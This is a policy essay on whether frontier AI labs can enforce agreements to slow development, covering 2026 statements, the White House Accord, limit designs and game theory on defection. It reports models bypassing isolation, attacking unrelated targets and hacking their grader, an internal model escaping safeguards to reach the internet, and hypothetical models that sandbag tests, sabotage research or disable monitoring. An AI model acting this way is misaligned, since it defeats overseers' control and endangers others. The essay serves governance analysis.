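# Can AI labs' agreements to slow down together be enforced? The evidence from AI, nuclear safety, biotechnology and aviation

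## What is a pacing agreement, and what have the labs agreed so far?

In AI policy, pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the capabilities of AI models advance, without necessarily stopping development. In a pacing agreement, competing frontier labs (companies that develop models at or near the highest level of capability) accept the same limits on their pace. People have proposed slowing AI down since at least 2023. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all endorsed the idea on the same day.

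As of early December 2026, no pacing agreement is publicly known. Six companies have signed a joint document on AI safety, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but it does not limit how fast they develop AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have each delayed training new models, but each made the decision on its own. Most of the other evidence is opinion, though some of it is detailed and comes from people who could act on it.

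### Four things that reports call an agreement

Anyone following the headlines could easily have come away with a different impression. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, described rival executives who agreed in the sense of holding the same view. On the same day Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the three labs had been working together for several weeks. That was cooperation on safety, which labs can pursue at any speed. Two weeks later came a signed accord. It helps to separate four things:

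- One lab's promise. The lab writes the terms and can loosen or drop them later. Its rivals owe nothing in return.
- Parallel public statements. Several executives each say that the industry should slow down. If nobody has named a limit, nobody can break one.
- An agreement among labs. Each lab accepts a limit because the others accept it too. The parties have to settle what counts as a breach, and a lab that keeps its side has a grievance against one that does not.
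- A legal requirement. A legislature or regulator sets the limit, which then covers companies that never wanted it.

A pacing agreement is always among labs, but it doesn't have to limit their speed directly. For instance, labs could agree to safety-gated release, under which nobody may use or sell a model until it passes a stated safety test. This would slow them down whenever the test was hard to pass.

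The boundaries are not always clear. Labs might agree among themselves to lobby for a law, or a government might broker a deal and then back it. Even whether parallel statements count as an agreement is disputed. In September, chatbot subscribers sued four labs, claiming that statements by the labs' leaders already amounted to an illegal agreement. The distinction still matters because nobody can enforce an opinion, and a promise that a lab made only to itself is not much easier to enforce.

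### June to early September: everyone asks someone else

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in an essay that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and make government testing of models mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Until then, safety advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly pursued measures that preserved future options, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. Amodei now called these insufficient. He also linked to an Anthropic piece on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models are used to build better AI models, which then do the same. That process is the main reason people in the labs started to talk about pace as a problem separate from the safety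 of any particular model.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools, both technical and institutional, for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They wanted it to be possible to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet.

They reasoned that society may need the option to buy time, because the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. But in their view, each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone at once.

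The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. Their signatures did not bind their employers, and those who added comments did so in a personal capacity. John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, wrote that he would also like to see labs start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. There is no public evidence that labs have started doing so.

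The worry became more concrete in August, when OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). A swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. No one was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

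In a letter dated 3 September, five state lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier labs to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the labs would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify independently (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The five were the lead lawmakers behind what they described as the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety. They presented the framework as an addition to government action, needed because AI was likely to move faster than legislatures.

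This letter comes closer than any other document of 2026 to describing a pacing agreement. It has two of the necessary parts, common terms and outside verification, but no limit, deadline or penalty for a lab that cheats. It also binds nobody, since a legislator's letter is not a law. But it is informative because the legislators who wrote it had already passed the toughest state rules in the country and still thought that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

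### 12 September: an essay and three replies

Nine days after the date on that letter, Amodei published a plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons why he had changed his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had persuaded him that a more capable swarm, no better aligned with its developers' intentions, could do catastrophic damage. He thought that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

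He was careful about what he meant by pacing. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", he wrote. Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside assessors ongoing access close to an employee's, so that they can verify the lab's safety commitments and report incidents.
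2. Democratic coordination. Frontier labs in democratic countries settle on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach terms with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified.

A pacing agreement would belong to the second step. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first, which he said it would take unilaterally. Embedded evaluators do not slow a lab down, but they could later check whether it was keeping to a limit, if there were one. Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination in the second step were "legally challenging" and would require government support, which largely explains why he could publish only an essay that day.

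Three other AI leaders responded to Amodei's essay the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern. About an hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, quoted it on X with the words "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said that the details needed working through.

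These replies commit the companies to little. Hassabis's caveat about the details covers nearly everything an agreement would contain. None of the three men named a limit or a date, or said what his company would do if the others did the same. Altman did say in an interview released that day that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That decision has a real cost, but it concerns financing rather than the pace of AI development.

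Still, the replies had some value. Musk's was a reversal, and rivals who say publicly that they would prefer a slower race have at least told one another that an offer might be welcome. Berkowitz reserved judgement on whether the labs agreed about what "slow" meant. David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, the talk of slowing down would look like a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that incumbents had shaped to suit themselves.

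The labs could in theory have accepted the dare at any time. Huamani and Chan wrote that competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from Trump stood in the way.

### 29 September: the White House Accord

Seventeen days later the same companies did sign a joint document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman (its president) for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the accord does not focus specifically on machines smarter than people.

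Its core is a set of four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, takes one by one. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into or access technical systems in unintended ways.
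2. An internal team that checks whether those controls, and the monitoring and detection around them, work as intended, and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company remedies what they identify.

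This sensible structure is close to how large companies already organise financial controls, with an internal audit function, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But none of the four layers caps computing power, imposes a delay or sets a level of capability at which training has to stop. A company could double its rate of progress and comply in full, as long as it monitored the results and had someone check the monitoring. The Accord might slow a lab down indirectly, if an auditor found a serious fault and the board held a model back until engineers had fixed it, but each board would decide for itself how long to wait.

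The signatories also declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", whereas a pacing agreement would give each lab obligations to the others. The companies' only joint commitment was to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. Labs could conceivably use those meetings to negotiate a limit on pace, but the Accord doesn't commit them to discuss one.

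The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start". Deutscher points out that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices.

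According to Parekh's newsletter commentary *AI* (2026), Huang dissented when the other executives backed Amodei's first essay. He apparently had no difficulty signing the Accord, which is perhaps the best evidence that no one understood it as a limit on pace.

### 30 November: from coordination to legislation

Amodei returned to the subject two months later, and by then he was mainly addressing Congress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei restated his three steps and then outlined a federal law built on five principles. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh fill in most of the content:

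1. Risk assessment. A company would assess the risks every time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or third parties that they license, would test frontier models. The government could block commercial releases and also internal training or use, through a defined administrative process.
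3. Embedded evaluators. The access that Anthropic had offered voluntarily would become compulsory for every frontier lab.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. One possible form is a waiting period before a lab may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. Pacing the frontier. Thresholds of capability would block the training or deployment of models that lacked matching gains in safety and security.

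The fourth and fifth principles would limit pace directly, and the blocking power in the second could do so in particular cases. All of this would be required by law, unlike the coordination among companies that he had described in September. The most prominent advocate of pacing therefore does not think that the labs' promises to one another would be enough. He wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because even if most of them are careful, "the defection of one company" (breaking the common standard while others keep it) is enough to endanger the public.

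Whether Congress will act is uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have said AI will be a priority, but one political scientist told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed.

Meanwhile, Anthropic has taken several of these steps alone. It delayed pre-training its next model, the first and largest stage of building one, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period and paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. More than 100 further staff are moving to safety and security work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Unlike the September statements, these steps actually reduce the pace. But Anthropic can reverse them. Amodei describes them as experiments, according to Parekh,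 and no other lab has any claim against Anthropic if it ends them early. The waiting period is also well short of the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) connects this gap to pressure from investors.

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman proposed evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They added that labs should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI had by then delayed training too. In September it held back its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

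Both proposals would make further progress conditional on safety, and both rely on thresholds. But neither lab offered the other terms, and OpenAI's principles leave the limits to "evolve" and don't specify who would set them. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, read the statement as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems a little harsh for a document that OpenAI presents as a starting point, though a lab could endorse every word without changing its plans.

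The labs have since moved a little closer to common practice on safety controls. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the Accord's signatories are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. These deadlines are for checking how labs control their models, so a lab can meet them all without slowing its training.

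Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to share a measure of pace. OpenAI has proposed tracking capability by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text, and Amodei has credited the idea. Euronews reported in *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (8 December 2026) that the two companies agree on measuring but not on the limit.

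## What would an agreement limit, and how much time would it buy?

Even if Anthropic and OpenAI measure progress the same way, they still have to choose what to restrict. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) sorts the options into input limits, which reduce the resources that go into AI development; safety gates, which a lab must pass before it goes further; and speed limits, which cap how much progress a lab can make in a given period.

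The proposed limits all apply to how a frontier lab uses its computing power, or compute. Labs use compute to train new models, to run experiments in search of better training methods, and to run finished models, which is called inference. Some inference serves customers, and the rest is for the lab's own use, which increasingly includes having models do AI research.

The most detailed designs come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown than any lab has offered. It wrote them mostly as proposals for US regulation, but rival labs could agree to nearly all the same terms.

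### A waiting period before a new model does research

A waiting period restricts what a lab may do with a model it has already built. Amodei's version, quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would apply to any frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities". For 60 to 90 days, the lab could test or sell the model but could not use it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. The period ends when the time runs out, whatever testing has found, so if tests found something worrying in week three, another rule would have to keep the model out of research after day 90. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic's own waiting period lasts 14 days and could grow over time.

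Recursive self-improvement is a loop, so a fixed wait in each cycle slows the whole process and gives people some time to find out what the newest model is like.

The AI Futures Project would like a longer wait. In August Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested that labs do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. They saw several advantages beyond the delay itself:

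- A model capable of sabotaging research, or of secretly shaping its successor's goals, would get the chance to do so later.
- The public would probably get each model before the lab's own researchers did, which gives society more warning than the usual order.
- The rule costs most in worlds where AI speeds up research a great deal. Someone who doubts that this will happen should expect to lose little by accepting it.

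*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a related design, a freeze, which bars any model above a set capability level from doing AI research, however old the model is.

A lab could comply with a waiting period and still defeat its purpose in several ways. It could make a series of small improvements, none "significantly" better than the last, so that the waiting period never began. It could declare a model finished early and keep tuning it during the wait. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a lab might also do its research with another company's public model, or have its own model do the work outside the company and bring the results back in. If the agreement covered only a lab's own models, two labs with staggered release dates could each do research with the other's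 latest model.

### A research compute cap

A research compute cap limits the share of its compute that a lab can use to make models more capable. It applies from the agreed start date until the parties change it, so it needs no trigger.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how a lab would work out its share:

1. The lab logs every job on its chips, with the number of GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), the type of chip and the person or account responsible.
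2. It converts these hours to a common unit, because a newer chip does more in an hour than an older one.
3. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes training, experiments on algorithms and data, and any internal use of models that supports these. Research that helps both safety and capabilities also counts.
4. The lab estimates how much compute sat idle, and then publishes the shares for an outside auditor to verify.

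In their made-up example, capabilities work takes 66% of compute before the cap and 20% after it. Most of the difference goes to serving customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%. The shares for research that does not advance capabilities and for classifiers that detect misuse each rise from 4% to 11%.

The weak point is separating capabilities work from safety research. Dean and Larsen concede that capabilities work is hard to define crisply and that there are many edge cases. A team could describe an experiment as safety research and still learn from it how to train a stronger model. Dean and Larsen worry most about this kind of mislabeling and about work on compute outside the lab's records, and they note that both can happen without any intent to deceive. Leicht also considers input limits fairly easy to game.

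In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed avoiding the sorting problem by setting minimum shares instead, with perhaps 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the lab would have to publish. Auditors would then only need to check that the lab had published. A lab that used this compute for capabilities research would pay for all of it and give the benefits to its competitors. However, labs might protect their best code and algorithms by keeping them out of the safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant. Lifland and colleagues suggested starting at about 5% while labs and auditors worked out the details.

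Another problem with a percentage cap is that the research compute it allows grows as labs keep buying chips. If a lab's total compute doubles, a 15% cap allows twice as much research compute as before. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, offers a version that avoids this by fixing the limit at 10% of what a company was spending on compute at the end of 2026.

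How much would a cap slow research? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Suppose a lab's total compute stays the same but the share used for research falls from 66% to 20%, leaving 30% of the original research compute. If labour does not change, software progress continues at about 58% of its old speed. But AI systems that do research run on the same capped compute, and if labour fell in proportion, progress would drop to 30% of its old speed. The exponents are assumed, so these estimates are useful for little more than showing that the cap slows progress more as AI does more of the research.

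A report by the evaluation group METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's AI research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that faster researchers also give a lab a reason to buy more compute for them to use. After accounting for this, Tadepalli estimates AI's share at less than half, which makes compute look like a better target for restrictions.

### A cap on training compute

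The easiest limit to write down is a maximum number of computing operations for training any single model. A lab stops training a model when it reaches that number, and the limit stays fixed until the parties raise it. Draft treaties on AI use similar thresholds.

A limit on training compute is also easy to get round. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that capability comes from ever larger pretraining runs, when companies were already finding gains in inference-time reasoning, where a model uses more compute to work out each answer. Without breaking the agreement, a lab could train a model up to the limit and then have it use more compute on each answer. It could also train a stronger model within the same limit by using better data and algorithms.

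Caps on total compute do better in theory. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of task that AI can complete, and finds that if compute grows half as fast, this length also grows half as fast. But the calculation covers compute for both experiments and training, so it lends little support to a cap on training alone. It also assumes there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more chips. In 2026, people in the labs are most worried about something close to this.

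### Safety cases, triggered pauses and gated release

The remaining designs make progress depend on evidence about safety.

Under safety-case pacing, a lab writes a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a model is safe enough for a stated use. If third-party auditors read it and are not convinced, the lab halts until it has dealt with their objections. An agreement can require a safety case before a lab begins training a model, uses it internally or deploys it. Amodei's fifth principle is a form of safety-case pacing.

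A limit on risk can be measured only if the parties attach a number to the risk. Lifland and colleagues tried to do this with an example. They supposed that AI would take 1.5 years at full speed to go from fully automating coding to beating top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way. They thought a good safety-case regime might reduce that chance to about 40%, which would allow each of three companies roughly a 1% risk per month. They acknowledged that this limit was enormously high and that even keeping to it might be extremely difficult.

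A lab that wanted only to satisfy the wording could define the stated use narrowly or choose assumptions that made its argument work. Westover adds that labs would have a reason to avoid tests in which a model might behave badly.

An older design tied the labs to one another more directly. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed that labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. A lab whose model failed would pause certain research and development and notify the other labs, which would then pause related work. All the labs would study the capability, put precautions in place, and resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds.

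This kind of agreement is attractive because a lab that finds a danger does not fall behind by reporting it. But a lab acting in bad faith could comply and still have nothing to report, either by running only the agreed tests or by training its model to do badly on them.

Safety-gated release is the mildest of these designs. It applies only when a lab wants to sell or publish a model, and the restriction ends when the model passes a stated test. A lab whose model fails could keep running it internally for months and use it to write the code for its successor. If the danger is recursive self-improvement, the rule therefore doesn't cover the use that matters most. Amodei's November outline avoids this by covering internal training and use as well as commercial release.

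### How much time the limits would buy

The AI Futures Project has put several of these measures through its own model of AI progress. The results for Amodei's proposals come from Lifland's reaction to the November essay:

- **A waiting period of 60 to 90 days** would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. This generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model.
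- **Anthropic's 14-day waiting period** would delay the same two milestones by about 2 weeks and 4 weeks, if it stayed in force throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI comes to automate its own development.
- **Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining** would delay dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, with other research continuing.

These figures are all medians of wide distributions. A waiting period delays the first milestone by about the length of the wait, and the second by about twice that or slightly less. That seems reasonable, since a lab that always works with tools two months out of date should reach the first milestone roughly two months late, and the lag continues to delay it afterwards.

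The estimated delay from a research compute cap is much longer. In a companion post to their proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by about a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover unless governments used it to set up something more durable.

None of these figures is reliable enough to depend on heavily. They come from a single group, which favours caps and built the model, and nobody can check them against past takeoffs. A 15% cap is also a much harsher measure than a two-month wait, so the gap between the estimates doesn't show that caps are the better policy. In the group's own comparison, elifland and romeo rate caps as only similarly good to waiting periods or freezes, or slightly better. They would ideally use both kinds of measure, because a cap slows research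 immediately, while a waiting period or freeze brings more of its benefits later.

The time gained also depends on which labs wait. If only Anthropic keeps its 14-day rule and a rival reaches full automation first, the world gains less than two weeks and possibly nothing.

### Why delaying one training run does so little

Anthropic postponed its largest training run by 42 days. In the model, every two or three weeks of waiting produces one day of delay.

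A training run is only one step in making a better model. While the run is delayed, researchers keep testing algorithms, cleaning data and tuning their existing models, with help from those models. They can also run experiments on the chips that the training run would have used. When pretraining begins in January, it uses better methods and data than it would have in November. The model comes out late but is more capable than it would have been, which makes up most of the lost time.

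In his post on compute disclosures, Lifland calls the build-up of unused improvements a "software overhang". It can make things worse than a small delay would suggest, because progress may come in a sudden burst when the training run goes ahead, and someone could steal the improvements in the meantime. He therefore wants labs to slow their software research as well as their training runs.

Lifland thinks that 2 to 3 days is a slight underestimate. The estimate also reflects only part of the delay's purpose. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company meant to use the time to improve security and alignment. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the decision, and reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress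 by January. Six weeks of work on safeguards before a model exists could be worthwhile even if the model's successor arrives almost on schedule. But postponing a training run is a weak term in a pacing agreement unless the agreement also limits research.

### Safety cases or compute caps?

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want embedded evaluators, mandatory testing and a waiting period. They disagree about whether the main limit should depend on how dangerous a model is.

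Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that AI can be built safely. If he is right, it makes sense to use a gate that lets a lab proceed once it has done the safety work. A uniform cap would slow a lab that had solved its safety problems as much as one that had ignored them.

Westover first objects that restricting only dangerous models takes effect too late and covers too few risks. Even if a test could perfectly predict whether deploying a model would cause direct harm, a lab could pass it every time and still discover algorithms that a hostile government then stole, because AI companies' security is poor. Waiting until danger is near also assumes that labs can slow down as quickly as expected. And rivals will find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a lab that makes a sacrifice now has shown that it is serious.

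Westover's other main objection is that no such test exists. Nobody can yet say what a convincing safety argument would look like for a model powerful enough to do serious harm. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and he expects that they would mostly approve it, so the companies would carry on as before. He also thinks that vague standards would leave room for favouritism, and that an overcautious auditor might hold labs back for so long that an adversary built powerful AI first.

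The AI Futures Project itself offers the best reply to this. In August, Lifland and colleagues described risk limits enforced by third-party assessors as their best guess at the ideal regime. They argued that a constant cap gains most of its extra time at low levels of capability, when time is worth less because the risks are smaller and the AI models available to help with safety research are less capable. Safety cases also allow for a more precise response. If a lab catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, withdrawing that model until the lab has a fix is more useful than slowing everything down. A lab that needs to lower its assessed risk also has a reason to choose safer methods, even if they are less efficient.

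The group has not really reversed itself, because its August post already warned that companies would put pressure on the assessors and that a poor version could crowd out better rules. It thinks safety cases would be better if competent assessors existed, and that labs need to slow down before then. Amodei's position requires more optimism about how soon auditors could do the job, and his proposal is for a law backed by a government agency. An agreement among labs would have to rely on whatever auditors they could all accept.

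The economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) also complicates the case for caps. It compares taking extra compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research. Taking it from customers early on doesn't change when capabilities arrive, but it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in the baseline, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point.

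Dean and Larsen's example moves compute in nearly the opposite direction, giving customers most of what it takes from capabilities research. If Gan is right, the minimum share for safety research could matter more than the cap. But his result depends on how much risk a given amount of safety research removes, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

Judging from these designs, I expect that rivals who do not trust each other would find it easier to agree on a number than on an argument.

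### One model under two schemes

An invented example shows how the two approaches treat the same events differently. A lab has a million identical chips and uses 660,000 for capabilities work. It plans to train a new model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. After training, tests show that the model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it.

Under a 20% research compute cap, the lab has 200,000 chips for all its capabilities work. If it trains the model as planned, only 100,000 are left for experiments and AI researchers, compared with 560,000 without the cap. It could instead train the model on 50,000 chips over about 180 days. Either way, its research slows from the first day. But once the model is ready, the lab can immediately use it to help develop the next one, even if it is faulty, as long as the work fits within the 200,000 chips.

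Under safety-case pacing, the auditors accept the lab's argument for starting, and training takes 90 days while the other 560,000 chips continue with research at full speed. The tests then reveal the fault, and the auditors refuse to allow internal use. The lab spends 60 days on a fix and a new safety case. During that time the faulty model does no research, but the lab's older models do, and the lab keeps improving the recipe for the next model. If the tests had missed the fault, the lab would have lost no time.

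## Why might a lab break an agreement it supports?

A lab could sincerely want a limit, sign up to it and still break it, whether the labs had agreed on a compute cap or on safety cases. Its leaders might find that the lab would do better by cheating. Or they might not want to cheat but suspect that a rival is about to. Game theorists usually model the first situation as a prisoner's dilemma and the second as an assurance game.

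### Greed and fear

Suppose two labs each choose whether to hold back or to race. The table shows how good each outcome is for one of them, on an invented scale.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| This lab races, the other holds back | 10 | 5 |
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| Both race | 3 | 3 |
| This lab holds back, the other races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does. A lab that races gets 10 instead of 6 if the other slows down, and 3 instead of 0 if the other races. Both labs therefore race and get 3, although both would prefer the 6 they would get by slowing down together. Promises don't help, because each lab gains by breaking its promise even if it is certain that the other will keep theirs.

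In the assurance game, a lab values racing alone less than joint restraint, perhaps because its leaders think a rushed model could escape their control. The lab will hold back if it is sure its rival will, but if it has doubts, it can break an agreement it would rather keep. With these scores, it has to be at least 75% sure of its rival to hold back. If it has three rivals who decide independently, and any one of them could ruin the agreement, it has to be about 91% sure of each.

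People at the labs talk more as if they were in the assurance game than the prisoner's dilemma. Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest", and Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Amodei argued that a coordinated strategy would buy time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the phrase "classic prisoner's dilemma", but that is Axios' own label.

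All of this is true in both games. In either column of the table, everyone prefers joint restraint to an open race. The games differ in what a lab would do if it knew its rivals were holding back, and no lab leader has publicly said what theirs would do. An answer would be weak evidence anyway, since a lab that planned to cheat would give the same one as a lab that didn't.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to help with monitoring and coordination, and also to "shift incentives". Monitoring and coordination would be enough in an assurance game. The request to shift incentives makes more sense if OpenAI thinks that at least one lab would gain by cheating. Even one such lab would give the others good reason to doubt that the agreement would last.

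### How patient would a lab have to be?

Labs compete for years, so rivals can respond later to a lab that cheats today. In each period, a lab scores T if it alone cheats, R if every lab holds back and P if every lab races. Suppose rivals take k periods to detect cheating, and every lab then races permanently. A lab gives the next period a weight of δ relative to the present one. At δ = 0.75, a score of 10 next period counts as 7.5 today.

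A lab that keeps the agreement gets R every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A lab that cheats gets T for k periods and P from then on, which is worth (T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k)/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is worth at least as much when

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the scores from the prisoner's dilemma (T = 10, R = 6, P = 3), the right-hand side is 4/7, or about 0.57. If rivals notice after one period, δ has to be at least 0.57. If they take three periods to notice, δ has to be at least 0.83.

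A fine can keep an impatient lab in the agreement. At δ = 0.75, keeping the agreement is worth 24 points, while cheating for three periods before anyone notices is worth about 28.2. The fine has to cover the difference of 4.2. But the lab pays it only after three periods, when a point is worth only 0.42 of a point now, so the fine has to be about 10 points, as much as the lab scores in one period as the only cheater.

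| Periods before rivals notice | δ needed without a fine | Fine needed at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | none |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 23 |

The scores are made up, but they show how sharply the fine can grow, from trivial in the second period to severe in the third. If a lab thinks there is only a 50% chance that anyone would collect the fine, the amount has to double.

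The result also depends on how much a lab gains by cheating. According to Huamani and Chan, Amodei wrote that a country that slows from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. If the same holds among labs, T is close to R and restraint is much easier. With T at 7 instead of 10, a δ of 0.63 is enough even when cheating stays secret for three periods.

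Fear of disaster also helps. If labs think an open race is worth nothing to them (P = 0), the δ needed for three periods drops from 0.83 to 0.74. But the same fear makes the threat to race less believable. Labs that think a race could end in catastrophe would harm themselves by starting one to punish a cheat, and the cheat might count on their reluctance.

### If the race could end soon

A lab's δ depends on both its impatience and whether it expects the agreement to still matter in the next period. Recursive self-improvement makes the second less certain. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* quotes Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as expecting AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. A lead of several months might then compound, because the lab with the best models would improve them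 fastest. Its rivals might never catch up, in which case it would have little to fear from their retaliation.

As a rough example, suppose a period is three months and a lab discounts the future by 3% per period. If the lab sees a 10% chance each period that somebody gains a decisive lead, δ is 0.97 × 0.90, or about 0.87, which is high enough to sustain restraint when detection takes three periods. At a 20% chance, δ falls to about 0.78 and restraint fails.

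This is still too optimistic, because it assumes the decisive lead happens regardless of what the lab does. Cheating would make the cheat more likely to win, which raises T. With T at 20, the δ needed for three periods rises from 0.83 to 0.94.

Nobody knows whether a lead would compound like this, since rivals might copy the methods or steal the model. But enforcement depends on whether each lab's leaders believe it would, and that belief could form suddenly. An agreement could hold for years and then collapse in the few months when it was most needed. However, a limit that works also slows the compounding, so a decisive lead becomes less likely in any given period and every lab has more reason to wait.

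### What should rivals know about each other?

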